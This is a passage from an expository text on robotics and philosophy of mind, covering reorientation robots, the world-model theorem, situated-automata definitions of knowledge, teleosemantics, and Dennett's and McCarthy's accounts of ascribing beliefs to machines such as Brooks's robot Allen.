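But Toto meets only part of the challenge. It can recognise corridor A but cannot think anything new about it, for instance that the floor is wet or that the people there dislike robots. Amir's LiSA, another layered robot, does take advice, because its layers contain sentences. Layered robots can therefore use symbols, and Kirsh's argument is about what the layers contain.

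### Robots in the rat's arena

Psychologists often explain an animal's behaviour by attributing an inner map to it. In a reorientation task, an animal must return to one corner of a rectangular arena. If the correct corner has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, so does the diagonally opposite corner, and rats in a bare arena often go to that one by mistake. One standard explanation of these rotational errors is that the brain has a "geometric module" that encodes the shape of the arena.

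*Reorientation without Representation*, a section of Dawson's textbook on cognitive science, describes robots that make the same errors without encoding any shape. Lund and Miglino (1998) used puck-shaped Khepera robots, which have two wheels and eight proximity sensors. The control system consisted only of weighted connections from the sensors to the motors. A computer tried many sets of weights, kept those that brought the robot closest to the goal, altered them slightly and repeated the process for 30 generations. The final robot reached the correct corner in 41 percent of trials and the opposite corner in another 41 percent, much as rats do.

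Away from the walls, the robot curves gently to the left, which brings it to a long wall from each of its eight starting points. It then turns left and follows the wall into a corner, which is always the correct one or the one opposite. The robot does worse in an arena of a slightly different size. Nolfi (2002) avoided this problem by evolving robots for 500 generations in arenas of several sizes. These robots turned away from a corner at an angle that made them sense the next wall on one side if it was long and on the other if it was short.

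Dawson and two colleagues built antiSLAM, a LEGO robot with a subsumption architecture. Its lowest level slows each motor as obstacles get closer, and the next turns the robot when it has stopped. A third level keeps it nearer to walls on its right, and the highest steers it towards light. In a plain rectangular arena, antiSLAM makes rotational errors. It finds the target reliably when there is a light in the target corner. When the experimenters move the light to the wrong corner, its choices show the same mixture of influences as animals' choices do. Dawson stresses that it has no map and doesn't even represent a goal.

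These robots show that rotational errors alone are not good evidence for an inner map, but they don't rule out that rats have one. The Khepera's goal was fixed while its weights were evolving, and antiSLAM's preference for one side was wired in, whereas a rat can learn during an experiment which corner holds the food.

Better evidence would come from situations where a map and a set of reflexes lead to different behaviour. Changing the size of the arena is one such situation, since it disrupted the behaviour of Lund and Miglino's robot. Dawson also recommends recording the path an animal takes, which studies of reorientation rarely report. Vera and Simon mention that a chimpanzee carried to hidden food by a roundabout route will later go straight there if it knows the area, which would be hard to explain by reflexes.

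### The world-model theorem

Researchers have also tried to prove that some agents must contain a model of the world. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, including goals with several steps, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The agent can observe the complete state of its environment, and what happens next depends only on that state and on what the agent does. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
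- The agent accepts goals, and its policy, the rule by which it acts, determines an action for each goal and situation.
- For a sufficiently diverse set of goals, the agent's regret is bounded, which means that it never falls too far short of the best possible performance.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can push a door that opens on 80 percent of pushes. An experimenter offers it two goals for the next 100 pushes: the door should open at most k times, or more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. If k is 50, a capable agent commits to "more than 50", and if k is 90, it commits to "at most 90". The agent switches when k is around 80, so the experimenter can infer how likely the door is to open. Repeating this for every action in every state produces a complete model of how the environment behaves. The error shrinks in proportion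 to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals, roughly the number of steps they require, so goals four times as deep halve the error.

Allen doesn't meet these conditions, mainly because it can't accept the goals. Pathplan takes one angle and one distance, and nothing in the wiring could make Allen go to the door, then to the window and then back. Allen's sonars also show only part of a room, but this matters less because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything. Toto comes closer to meeting the conditions, since it can go to any landmark it knows, and it is probably no coincidence that it needs a map to do so. But it has only one kind of goal and can't be given a sequence of places to visit.

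The theorem therefore doesn't apply to either robot. An agent that doesn't meet the conditions may still have a model of its surroundings, as Toto does.

An agent that meets the conditions "contains a world model" only in the sense that an experimenter could work out how the environment behaves from the agent's policy. The agent doesn't need a separate part that stores the model or that it consults before acting, so the theorem leaves Ramsey's question open. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that people use the term for anything from learned simulators to programs that generate video.

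The theorem is still relevant because Brooks believed that his approach could eventually cover all of intelligence, including human intelligence. If a layered robot were general enough to satisfy the theorem, its behaviour would encode a detailed model of the world. The robot could still have no symbols or central store, and its engineers might be unable to locate the model in the wiring.

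## Knowledge defined by correlation with the environment

An engineer can list what Shakey knows by printing its formulas, but Allen has no formulas to print. In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who worked at SRI, where Shakey was built, developed a definition of knowledge that also covers machines without formulas. Their situated-automata approach defines knowledge as a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its surroundings. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasts this with the usual view that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from other stored sentences.

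### A register with one bit

A component is any part of the machine that can be in different states, such as a wire, a register or a whole layer. The definition reads:

A component in state v knows p if and only if p holds in every possible situation in which the component is in state v.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, write this as K(x, p) and say that component x "carries the information" that p. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, express it with sets. A situation is a pair (w, t), where w is a complete course that events could take and t is a moment in it. A proposition is the set of situations in which it holds. The total information in value v of component a is then

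M_a(v) = {(w, t) : a has value v in w at time t}

and the component knows p if every situation in this set belongs to p.

Suppose a register holds 1 when a sonar echo returns from within a metre, and 0 otherwise. The designer considers three situations possible:

| Situation | Register | Way ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A: open floor | 0 | clear |
| B: a person half a metre ahead | 1 | blocked |
| C: a wall half a metre ahead, square to the robot | 1 | blocked |

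The register holds 1 in B and C. Something solid is within a metre in both, so by this definition the register knows that something solid is within a metre. It doesn't know that a person is there, because there is no person in C. The register holds 0 only in A, so it then knows that the way is clear. Silence on Allen's halt wire could carry the same information, since silence is one of the wire's possible states.

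The set of possible situations can be extended with D, in which a smooth, slanting wall half a metre ahead reflects the beam away to the side. No echo returns, so the register holds 0 although the way is blocked. Because 0 now occurs in both A and D, a register holding 0 no longer knows that the way is clear, even in A, where the floor is open. It knows only that either the floor is open or a slanting wall is ahead. The value 1 carries the same information as before.

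### Knowledge without reasoning

If the register knows p, then p is true, because p holds in every situation in which the register has its present value, and the actual situation is one of them. If the register knows p and q follows from p, then it also knows q, because q holds wherever p does.

Under this definition, the register also knows that it knows p, because whether it knows p depends only on its value, which is the same in every situation in the set. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, use the same definition and note that it satisfies all the axioms of S5, a standard logic of knowledge.

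The register knows every consequence of what it knows without doing any reasoning, because these consequences are facts about which sets of situations contain which others. A person would have to reason endlessly to draw them all. The register also knows that 7 is a prime number, since that is true in every situation, so knowing in this sense requires very little. Fagin and his colleagues call this notion of knowledge external, because a designer can use it to reason about the system but a component can't use it to answer questions.

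Knowledge also combines across components. If component a has value u and component b has value v, the information in the pair is

M_[a,b](u, v) = M_a(u) ∩ M_b(v)

If a register for the front sonar knows that something is close ahead, and another for the left sonar knows that something is close on the left, the pair knows both, even if no wire connects the two registers. The robot as a whole can therefore know that it is blocked on two sides even though none of its modules can react to that fact.

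To make the fact useful, a designer has to combine the two values in a component that acts on them. Rosenschein and Kaelbling point out that a circuit only two gates deep can compute any such function of finitely many bits, but the number of gates may grow exponentially. A register's knowledge includes its consequences without any extra computation, but the robot needs hardware to act on them.

Processing can also destroy information. When a component maps two different values to the same output, the output carries only the disjunction of what each value carried. In Allen, two equally close obstacles on opposite sides produce forces that cancel, so Feelforce's sum is zero, as it would be in an empty room, even though the sonar map distinguishes the two situations.

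### From a specification to a circuit

Designers can do the logical reasoning before the robot runs. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's compiler Ruler takes statements about what the inputs mean, what always holds in the world and how the world changes. It also takes a statement of what the output should mean, and searches for proofs from which it can build a circuit. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, an overview from 1994, quotes an example of Kaelbling's with these statements:

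- Input: bit 1 is on only when it is raining.
- Constant fact: rain always makes the ground wet.
- Change: wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out.
- Output: the output bit should be on only when the ground is wet.

Suppose that a second bit, bit 2, is on only when the sun is not out. The circuit then needs one OR gate, one AND gate and one bit of memory. Its output is on if bit 1 is on, or if the output was on a moment ago and bit 2 is on now. The circuit contains no sentence about rain. The ground is wet whenever the output is on, but it can also be wet when the output is off, because the output goes off when the sun comes out and the ground may take hours to dry.

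The general construction starts from the meanings that the designer wants the circuit's values to have. Let M(v) be the intended meaning of value v, and let R(φ) be the value that best expresses the proposition φ. Let S(φ) be the strongest proposition that must hold at the next moment if φ holds now. When the circuit has value v and receives input u, its next value is

f(u, v) = R(S(M_in(u) ∩ M(v)))

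The circuit combines the meanings of the input and the old value, then moves to the value that best expresses what must be true next. A proof by induction shows that if the inputs' meanings are always true, the values' meanings are too. The first value's meaning is true because the compiler derives it from a true description of the start. If the meanings of the present value and input are true, S produces a proposition that is true at the next moment, and R can only return a value whose meaning follows from that proposition.

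Ruler restricts designers to rules like those of the programming language Prolog, because with an unrestricted language the search for proofs may be impossible to complete. Stopping the search early is safe, since the resulting circuit merely carries less information. Rosenschein and Kaelbling tested the compiler only on several small examples of tracking and grouping objects. Kaelbling's *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* argues that symbolic representations inside the running machine are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but accepts that they are sometimes preferable.

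Kaelbling and Rosenschein disagree with Brooks about how to divide the design work. They acknowledge that his layers let a designer think only about the sensing that a particular activity needs, but they argue that in practice this produces very specific behaviours and few elements that can be recombined freely. They prefer to design perception and action separately, and their second compiler, Gapps, builds the part that selects actions.

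They also define goals in terms of information. A component has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies N, a fixed top-level goal that they call "Nirvana":

G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)

This definition of a goal helps a designer derive subgoals, but it is a poor account of desire. Kaelbling and Rosenschein themselves observe that an impossible condition always counts as a goal, because it implies everything. Worse, once a component knows that N already holds, every condition implies N given what the component knows, so every condition counts as one of its goals.

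### Two layers cannot know incompatible things

The proof takes two lines:

1. If one layer knows p and another knows q, then p and q are both true in the actual situation.
2. If p and q are incompatible, no situation makes both true, so the two layers can't know them at the same time.

When two layers make conflicting assumptions, at least one of them therefore doesn't know that its assumption holds. Sometimes neither layer knows. For example, the patrol robot's camera can't distinguish an open door from a closed one, so neither the layer that assumes the door is open nor the layer that assumes it is closed knows which it is.

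The definition can show which layer lacked knowledge at Allen's wall. Suppose the sonar's only fault is that stray bounces make some readings too long, so the first surface in the sonar's path is never further away than the reading. A reading of half a metre then carries the information that something is within half a metre, and the obstacle-avoiding layer knows this. A reading of 6 metres doesn't carry the information that the first 6 metres are free, so the exploring layer never knows from such a reading that a corridor is open, even though it often is.

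Under this definition, the exploring layer can't be called wrong, because a state that can occur without p doesn't carry the information that p, and so can't carry it falsely. With situation D in the table, the register carries one less piece of information, but it doesn't carry any false information. The definition therefore leaves out false beliefs, such as Sydney's belief that there is beer in an empty fridge.

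Rosenschein, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Acting to Gain Information*, distinguish the information a state objectively carries from the meaning a designer assigns to it, and try to build machines in which the two agree. If a state counts as false when its assigned meaning is false, then whether the robot is mistaken depends on the designer's choice of meaning, and the designer could remove the mistake by assigning a different one.

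### Probable correlation

An obvious way to allow for error is to weaken "every possible situation" to "most". Suppose a state carries p if p is at least 95 percent probable given that state. In this made-up example, a robot has the sonar register and an infrared detector, and all 1,450 situations are equally probable:

| Sonar register | Infrared detector | Way clear | Way blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
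| 0 | off | 948 | 2 |
| 0 | on | 12 | 38 |
| 1 | on | 0 | 450 |

When the register is at 0, the way is clear in 960 of 1,000 situations, so the register carries "clear" at 96 percent. When the detector is on, the way is blocked in 488 of 500 situations, so the detector carries "blocked" at 97.6 percent. In the 50 situations in the middle row, the register is at 0 while the detector is on, so the robot carries both "clear" and "blocked". One of these must be false, so this definition allows both error and inconsistency between layers.

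Replacing strict correlation with probabilities also makes components hard to combine. Given both values in the middle row, the way is clear in only 12 of 50 situations, or 24 percent, compared with 96 percent given the register's value alone. Rosenschein and Kaelbling identify this as the main obstacle to a probabilistic version of their theory. Under strict correlation, a second component can add information but never undermine what the first one carries. A designer working with probabilities lacks that guarantee, so they can't establish what one module's output means and rely on that meaning wherever the module is used.

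A component is also no longer guaranteed to know the consequences of what it knows. If each of Allen's twelve sonars made it 96 percent probable that its direction was clear, and their errors were independent, the probability that all twelve were clear would be 0.96¹², or about 61 percent.

Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, tried to make combining information safe again by having the designer set limits within which a probability must stay, given only part of the robot's state. In the example, the designer couldn't promise that the probability of "clear" would stay above 90 percent once information from other components was added. Rosenschein, Burns and colleagues suggest another method, which attaches a confidence value to each claim, combines claims until they conflict, and then resets the disputed item to "no information". This would stop the robot from relying on either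 claim in the middle row, but it requires a part of the robot that receives both claims, and Allen's layers generally have no such part.

Even if components combined well, probability wouldn't determine what a state represents. If all 40 blocked situations with the register at 0 involve slanting walls, a reading of 0 indicates "clear" with 96 percent probability and "clear or a slanting wall" with 100 percent. In front of a slanting wall, the first is false and the second is true. The probabilities give no reason to treat the first as what the register represents, so the disjunction problem remains.

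### What a state is for

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan try to single out one of these claims by asking what a state is for. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarizes it, Dretske's account begins with an inner state C that indicates a condition F. Through conditioning, C comes to cause a movement because it indicates F. C then has the function of indicating F, and it can fail to do so. Since C also helps shape behaviour, Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

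A robot might bump into things until a learning process connects its sonar register to the brakes, because the value 1 correlated with obstacles. If electrical noise later sets the register to 1 in an empty hall, the register misrepresents the hall as blocked. Kaelbling's work on trial-and-error learning, demonstrated on a small mobile robot, suggests that machines can acquire connections in roughly this way. But Brooks chose Allen's connections himself, so on Dretske's account Allen's states have no functions of their own.

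Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory. The register shows one difficulty. If noise sometimes set it to 1 during learning, then strictly speaking it never indicated obstacles, so learning had no indicator to recruit. If noise never did so, we have to treat such noise as impossible during learning but possible afterwards.

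Millikan avoids this by looking at the component that uses a signal, which she calls its consumer. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates her view with monkeys that run up trees at a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. An alarm is true in circumstances where the listeners' response helps them survive. It needn't be reliable, so a leopard alarm can be false even if monkeys often give it when there is no leopard.

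The same reasoning applies to Allen's halt signal. Its consumer is Forward, which stops the wheels, and stopping serves its purpose only if something solid is ahead. The signal is therefore true exactly when something is there. This condition is very close to the layer's assumption, so Millikan's view in effect turns a layer's assumptions into the content of its signals. The exploring layer's goal is useful only if Allen can reach it, so at the wall, where Allen can't, the layer's message is false. On another day the same message might be true, but the layer still wouldn't know it.

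Such a signal may not amount to a belief, however. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* discuss bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them away from oxygen. On Millikan's account, the magnets represent the direction away from oxygen, not magnetic north, because only the former explains how swimming that way helps the bacteria. The magnets both describe a fact and direct an action. Allen's halt signal likewise indicates that something is ahead and directs the wheels to stop. Beliefs and desires have different directions of fit, and this signal has both, so it can't serve many different desires as Sydney's belief about the fridge does.

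An account based on function must also explain where the function comes from. L'Hôte (2009) says the foremost advantage of theories like Millikan's, which derive an inner state's function from natural selection, is that they can explain misrepresentation. Allen has no evolutionary history. The Khepera robots that find a corner of an arena come closer to having one, because a computer kept the connection weights that worked over 30 generations. For Allen, the obvious substitute is Brooks's purpose in designing it, but a designer's purpose can be unclear, as with the second layer of the hiding robot Squirt.

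### Which situations count as possible

Defining knowledge as strict correlation does not require purposes, but it does require a list of possible situations. The register counted as knowing that the way was clear only when D was left off the list. It counts as knowing everything that is true if the designer lists only the actual situation, and as knowing nothing about the room if the list includes a fault that can set the register to either value in any surroundings.

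Other parts of the robot can affect the list too. Suppose a new layer always turns the robot square to any wall before the sonar fires. Situation D can no longer occur, so the value 0 again carries the information that the way is clear, even though the register and the sonar are unchanged. Kaelbling and Rosenschein make the general point that the more tightly the rest of the system constrains what can happen, including how the robot acts, the more the designer can infer about the world from a given state.

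Fagin and his colleagues show that even the assumption that communication works can affect which states of knowledge are possible. They consider an agent, Alice, who doesn't know whether p is true. She does know that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, Bob doesn't know that it's false. They show that under certain assumptions Alice can't be in this state if p is about the weather in San Francisco. If p were false, Bob could send her the message "I don't know p", and she would learn that p was false, although neither of them had any information about the weather to begin with. Since that can't happen, p must be true, and Alice could work that out, which contradicts her not knowing whether p is true.

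But if p is "the line between us is working", the state is easy to produce. Alice sends Bob a greeting and waits. If the line works, Bob gets the greeting and knows that the line works. If the line is down, he can't tell whether it failed or Alice never wrote, and his message "I don't know p" can't reach her. The earlier argument depended on that message being able to reach her whether or not p was true.

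Anyone can check what information each state carries once the list of possible situations is fixed, and the list itself can be mistaken, so the designer doesn't simply decide what counts as knowledge. If the building has slanting glass walls, a designer who omits D is wrong about the building. The difficulty is deciding how remote a possibility must be before it can be left off the list. The definition takes the list as given, so it doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million electrical fault belongs on it.

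## Ascribing beliefs in order to predict behaviour

A visitor about to walk in front of Allen wants to know whether the robot will hit her. She can't list every possible situation and work out what each register carries. She will probably reason that the robot has noticed her, is trying to get to the far wall without touching anything, and will therefore go round her. Dennett's intentional stance is a theory of this kind of reasoning. It applies equally to people, mice and machines, and makes almost no claim about what is inside them.

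### The physical, design and intentional stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) introduces the idea with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. She can take any of three stances to predict the computer's next move.

From the physical stance, she starts with the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature. In principle, she could follow the electrical energy through the circuits until the computer typed its reply. Nobody could finish that calculation, so people mostly use this stance for simple breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

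Someone using the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that each part does what it was designed to do. For example, people who know typewriters use this stance to predict that a bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. The parts can be as large as a program that generates strategies or as small as a transistor.

A person playing chess against a computer takes the intentional stance when she predicts its move by asking which move would be best, given its goals, the rules of chess and the information it has, including any misinformation. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design, so this method was a human opponent's best hope against them.

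To predict behaviour from the design stance, we assume that nothing is broken, and to predict it from the intentional stance, we also assume that the design is good. If the program has a weakness in the endgame, a player who expects it to make the best move there will be wrong, and she can't foresee the error using the intentional stance alone.

A person can switch between stances as their purpose changes. Brooks takes the design stance when he works out that Whenlook will block Wander's headings. He needs the physical stance if Allen's battery is flat. When he walks across the room and trusts Allen to go round him, he is probably treating the robot much as the visitor does.

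Dennett calls something an intentional system if someone can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The system doesn't have to really have beliefs. Dennett says we could call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and still make the same predictions. He also holds that the same machine can be an intentional system for one person and not for another, depending on how each tries to predict its behaviour. In *True Believers* (1981), he requires the strategy to predict a large amount of the system's behaviour reliably, rather than only sometimes.

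### Working out what a system ought to believe

The intentional stance would be little use if the visitor had to find out Allen's beliefs before she could predict anything. Dennett's solution is to ascribe the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes three rough principles from him, which together make a recipe:

1. Ascribe the beliefs that the system ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it.
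2. Ascribe the desires that it ought to have, given its needs and the most practicable ways of meeting them.
3. Expect it to do whatever would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires.

If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, almost anyone can predict which way it will go. We suppose that it has seen both, wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat. We don't need to know how its brain works or what training it has had.

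*True Believers* adds a rule of thumb for the first step: the system is assumed to believe all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. For example, a passenger waiting for the train to Leeds will probably take in an announcement about it and may miss an equally loud one about the train to Bristol. Dennett starts with basic desires that people share, such as survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes will bring these about.

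With animals, we have some reason to expect the recipe to work, because natural selection tends to eliminate creatures that respond badly to common dangers. Dennett thinks we could even apply it to unfamiliar creatures on another planet once we knew what helps and harms them. Allen has no survival needs, so we have to base its desires on what Brooks built it to do, which is to avoid touching things and to visit distant places. This works less well for a robot like Squirt, whose second layer could have either of two purposes.

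The rule of thumb yields only true beliefs, so a false one needs its own explanation. Dennett observes that when someone does something unexpected, we first suppose that she didn't hear or see something, and only later doubt that she is rational. (How much rationality the stance has to assume matters most when a system seems to believe contradictory things, as Allen does at the wall.)

Successfully predicting what a system will do reveals little about how it works. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots that imitate a woman called Mary. The internal processes of one robot, Ruth, match Mary's as closely as you like. The other, Sally, produces the same outputs as Ruth from the same inputs but computes them differently, so its delays and errors may not match Mary's. Mary's beliefs and desires can be used to predict both robots' behaviour equally well. The visitor who correctly predicts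 that Allen will go round her has therefore learned nothing about whether it contains a map.

### McCarthy's thermostat

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes whether a statement like "the robot believes the way is clear" is legitimate from whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. A statement can meet one condition without meeting the other, because ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know and most useful for those whose structure we hardly know.

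McCarthy's example of a legitimate but nearly useless ascription is a thermostat. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees. It turns the heat on when the room falls to 19, turns it off when the room reaches 21, and changes nothing in between. He ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK, and at any time one of three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. The thermostat has no belief about whether the heat is on, since the heat can be either on or off when the temperature is in the middle range, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

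McCarthy admits that he defends the thermostat example partly to provoke people who regard all talk of machine beliefs as sloppy. It is easy to understand how a thermostat works without ascribing beliefs to it. But thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the same three beliefs fit all of them, so the ascription describes something that stays constant when the mechanism changes.

The thermostat probably fails McCarthy's own test of legitimacy if we take the test strictly. From "She believes the room is too cold" we can infer that a person may fetch a sweater, complain or close a window, but we can infer none of this about a thermostat. McCarthy replies to part of this worry by saying that we needn't credit the thermostat with the concept of being too cold, because the structure of the sentence belongs to our language and not to the device. The test then has to require only that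 the ascription carry some of the information it would carry about a person. The absence of a signal on Allen's halt wire would pass this weaker test too.

McCarthy's criteria apply to whole sets of beliefs. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Many versions of B are possible for the same machine. In a good one, the ascribed beliefs change sensibly as new information comes in, and they explain as much of the machine's behaviour as possible as doing what it believes will achieve its goals. If B₁ and B₂ account for the same behaviour and state changes, but B₂ ascribes all the beliefs that B₁ does and more, then B₁ is better because it is more economical.

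We can use this rule to decide which beliefs to ascribe to Allen when a person steps in front of it. We could ascribe only the belief that something solid is ahead, or add the belief that a person is ahead. Allen responds to a person standing still just as it responds to a cabinet with the same echoes, so the extra belief explains none of its behaviour and we should drop it. Even if a visitor thinks the robot has noticed *her*, she needs only the first belief to predict that it will go round.

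Stones have no beliefs under the same rule, because they do nothing that a belief would explain. McCarthy doesn't think complexity makes the difference. He remarks in a note that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. This is presumably because the driver of a 1970s car did nearly all the responding to the road.

McCarthy's own heating system shows how ascribing beliefs can help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither did. The controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. Asking about beliefs helped organise the search by giving him two places to look, but the plumber still had to find the fault, which was in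 a third.

### Three predictions about Allen

The beliefs, desires and predictions in the table below come from the recipe, and the last column describes what the wiring does. Only the first row describes something that Brooks reports seeing. The other two are inferences from the wiring.

| Situation | Ascribed belief | Ascribed desire | Prediction | What the modules do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps into Allen's path (reported) | Something is in the way, but there is room to go round | To reach the far point without touching anything | Allen goes round her and continues to the far point | Avoid adds the push from her echoes to Pathplan's heading, and Pathplan sends new headings after the detour |
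| The wheels slip on the way (inferred) | It has arrived at the far point | To reach the far point | Allen stops short and then looks for somewhere new | Integrate counts the slipping as progress, so Pathplan stops too early, and Whenlook later starts a new search |
| Allen is retreating from a person who has just left (inferred) | The way to the far point is clear again | To reach the far point | Allen turns back towards the far point immediately | Turn is waiting for the retreat to finish and ignores Avoid's new command, so the robot keeps retreating |

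The first prediction is right, and the visitor can make it without knowing that Allen has modules.

The second prediction is more interesting because the belief is false. Suppose the goal is 5 metres away and the wheels slip on a polished floor, adding half a metre to the distance measured. Integrate's total reaches 5 metres when Allen has travelled only 4.5. Someone who ascribes to Allen the belief that it has arrived will expect it to stop there, whereas someone who described it only as a machine that drives to distant points would expect it to cover the last half metre.

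Dennett makes a similar point about a man whom experimenters have rewarded for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. If they then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two lines look longer than it is, he will press the button under the line that looks longer. He acts on what he believes about the lengths, so a prediction based only on the actual lengths will fail.

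However, the recipe gives the right prediction for the second row only if the visitor knows that Allen measures distance by its wheels, and so can ascribe the false belief in advance. Dennett's first principle allows for this, because it bases beliefs on what a system can perceive, but how Allen perceives distance is already a small part of its design. A visitor who didn't know this could only watch the robot stop in the middle of the floor and say afterwards that it must think it has arrived.

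The recipe fails in the third row. Suppose the retreat takes four seconds and the person leaves after one. The sonar map shows the empty space within about a second, so by the recipe Allen ought to believe that the way is clear. It also wants to reach the far point. An agent with this belief and desire would turn round, but Allen keeps driving away from the far point for a couple of seconds.

We could try to save the prediction, as Dennett says we do with people, by supposing that Allen hasn't noticed the person leave. But if someone else steps close in front of the robot during those seconds, the halt signal stops it immediately. We would then have to say that during a retreat Allen notices people arriving but not leaving, which is strange to say about an agent but easy to say about Turn. As we add more assumptions like this, Dennett writes, intentional prediction becomes more and more cumbersome,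 and we eventually switch to the design stance.

The failure is also brief, because Pathplan can redirect the robot as soon as the retreat ends. The visitor was wrong about the next two seconds, but her prediction that Allen will get to the far point is still likely to be right. The intentional stance is therefore more useful for predicting the outcome of Allen's whole trip than for predicting a single movement.

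### The robots that chased anything

With the group's object-following program, by contrast, an observer may be inclined to ascribe more than the recipe supports. *Situated Vision in a Dynamic World* (Horswill and Brooks, 1988) describes a robot that chased moving objects using the two unreliable vision routines, each of which took over when the other failed. According to Brooks, the motion detector marks where in the picture something is moving, which gives the other routine a blob to track. The robot steers to keep this blob at a fixed place in the picture. Besides the plastic flamingo and the grey notebook, it followed a black trash can dragged on a string, a blue toy car on a blue floor and a drinking mug moved by hand.

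Someone watching the robot would say that it sees the flamingo and wants to stay close to it. They could then predict that the robot will turn left when the flamingo goes left, and it does. But the program has only positions in a picture that changes as the robot itself moves, and Brooks says that it does not contain "the notion of an identifiable object".

The lack of this notion should show up in the robot's behaviour, although Brooks reports no test of it. Suppose the tracker loses the flamingo just as the flamingo stops and somebody starts to pull the notebook across the floor beside it. The motion detector will mark the notebook, and the robot will follow it. If we had ascribed a desire to follow the flamingo, we would have expected the robot to wait for the flamingo or search for it. We could have avoided this mistake by applying McCarthy's economy rule, because the belief that "something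 is moving over there" explains the earlier chases as well as the belief that this is still the same flamingo.

Dennett discusses a similar case, a duckling that follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching. We are inclined to say that it "believes" this thing is its mother, but with quotation marks around the verb. He suggests that we hedge more as behaviour becomes less adaptable. A duckling that follows a boot keeps following that boot, whereas the robot would switch from the flamingo to a notebook. We should therefore hedge more when we ascribe to the robot a belief about which object it is following, but hardly at all when we ascribe to it a belief about where something is moving.

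### The lectern and the light switch

An obvious objection is that the intentional stance can be applied to anything. Dennett raises it in *True Believers* with the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. We can describe the lectern as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham similarly describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can pass current whenever it likes, but does so only when it believes we want it to, which we communicate by flicking it.

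Dennett replies that the description of the lectern gives us no new power to predict, because everyone already knew it would stay where it was. Shoham likewise finds the story about the switch coherent but pointless, because we have a simpler description of how switches work. McCarthy (1983) proposes much the same test, that ascribing human characteristics to things that aren't human is a good idea when it expresses something we can't express as conveniently in another way. He has no sympathy for someone who shouts that a computer terminal hates him and then hits it.

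The story about the lectern doesn't follow from the recipe, which derives beliefs from what a system can perceive. A lectern perceives nothing, so by the recipe it has no beliefs, including one about the centre of the world. Whoever tells the story picks the belief and the desire to match what the lectern was going to do anyway. The beliefs listed for Allen in the table came from the robot's situation before anyone looked at its behaviour, which is why the third prediction could fail.

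The light switch is harder to dismiss in this way, because it does respond to something. If we follow the recipe, we ascribe to it a belief about what we want, and every prediction we make comes true. The only objection is that "up is on, down is off" predicts the same things in fewer words.

Allen passes this test for the visitor. She could describe it simply as moving away from people, which predicts that it will retreat from her and stay away, or as driving towards distant places, which predicts that it will drive into her. To predict that it will go round her and then continue, she has to combine the two descriptions, and she can do that briefly by ascribing to it a desire to get somewhere without touching anything.

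A list of the robot's movements wouldn't help her either. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, a law about bodily movements predicts that the mouse will still take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. Anyone who supposes that the mouse wants to press the bar predicts a fifth step. Similarly, Allen turns differently around a chair than around a person, and the visitor's prediction covers both.

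### Predicting Allen with the wiring diagram

It is less clear that someone who has the wiring diagram gains anything from talk of beliefs. Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when we have reason to think a system is well designed and when predicting its behaviour from its design or physics is impractical. Predicting the chess computer's moves from its design was impractical because nobody could follow its program fast enough. Allen, by contrast, has only about a dozen modules, and none needs more than sixteen states.

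McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing. The listing doesn't show the program's present state, and a simulation may be far too slow or may need facts about the surroundings that nobody has. These two reasons apply to an engineer in the room with Allen. She can't see the numbers Pathplan is storing, and to simulate the next ten seconds she would need every echo, the exact timing of the modules' clocks and the path the visitor is about to take. She will probably just say that Allen will go round.

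But she doesn't have to choose between tracing every message and ascribing beliefs. She can read a few short rules from the diagram:

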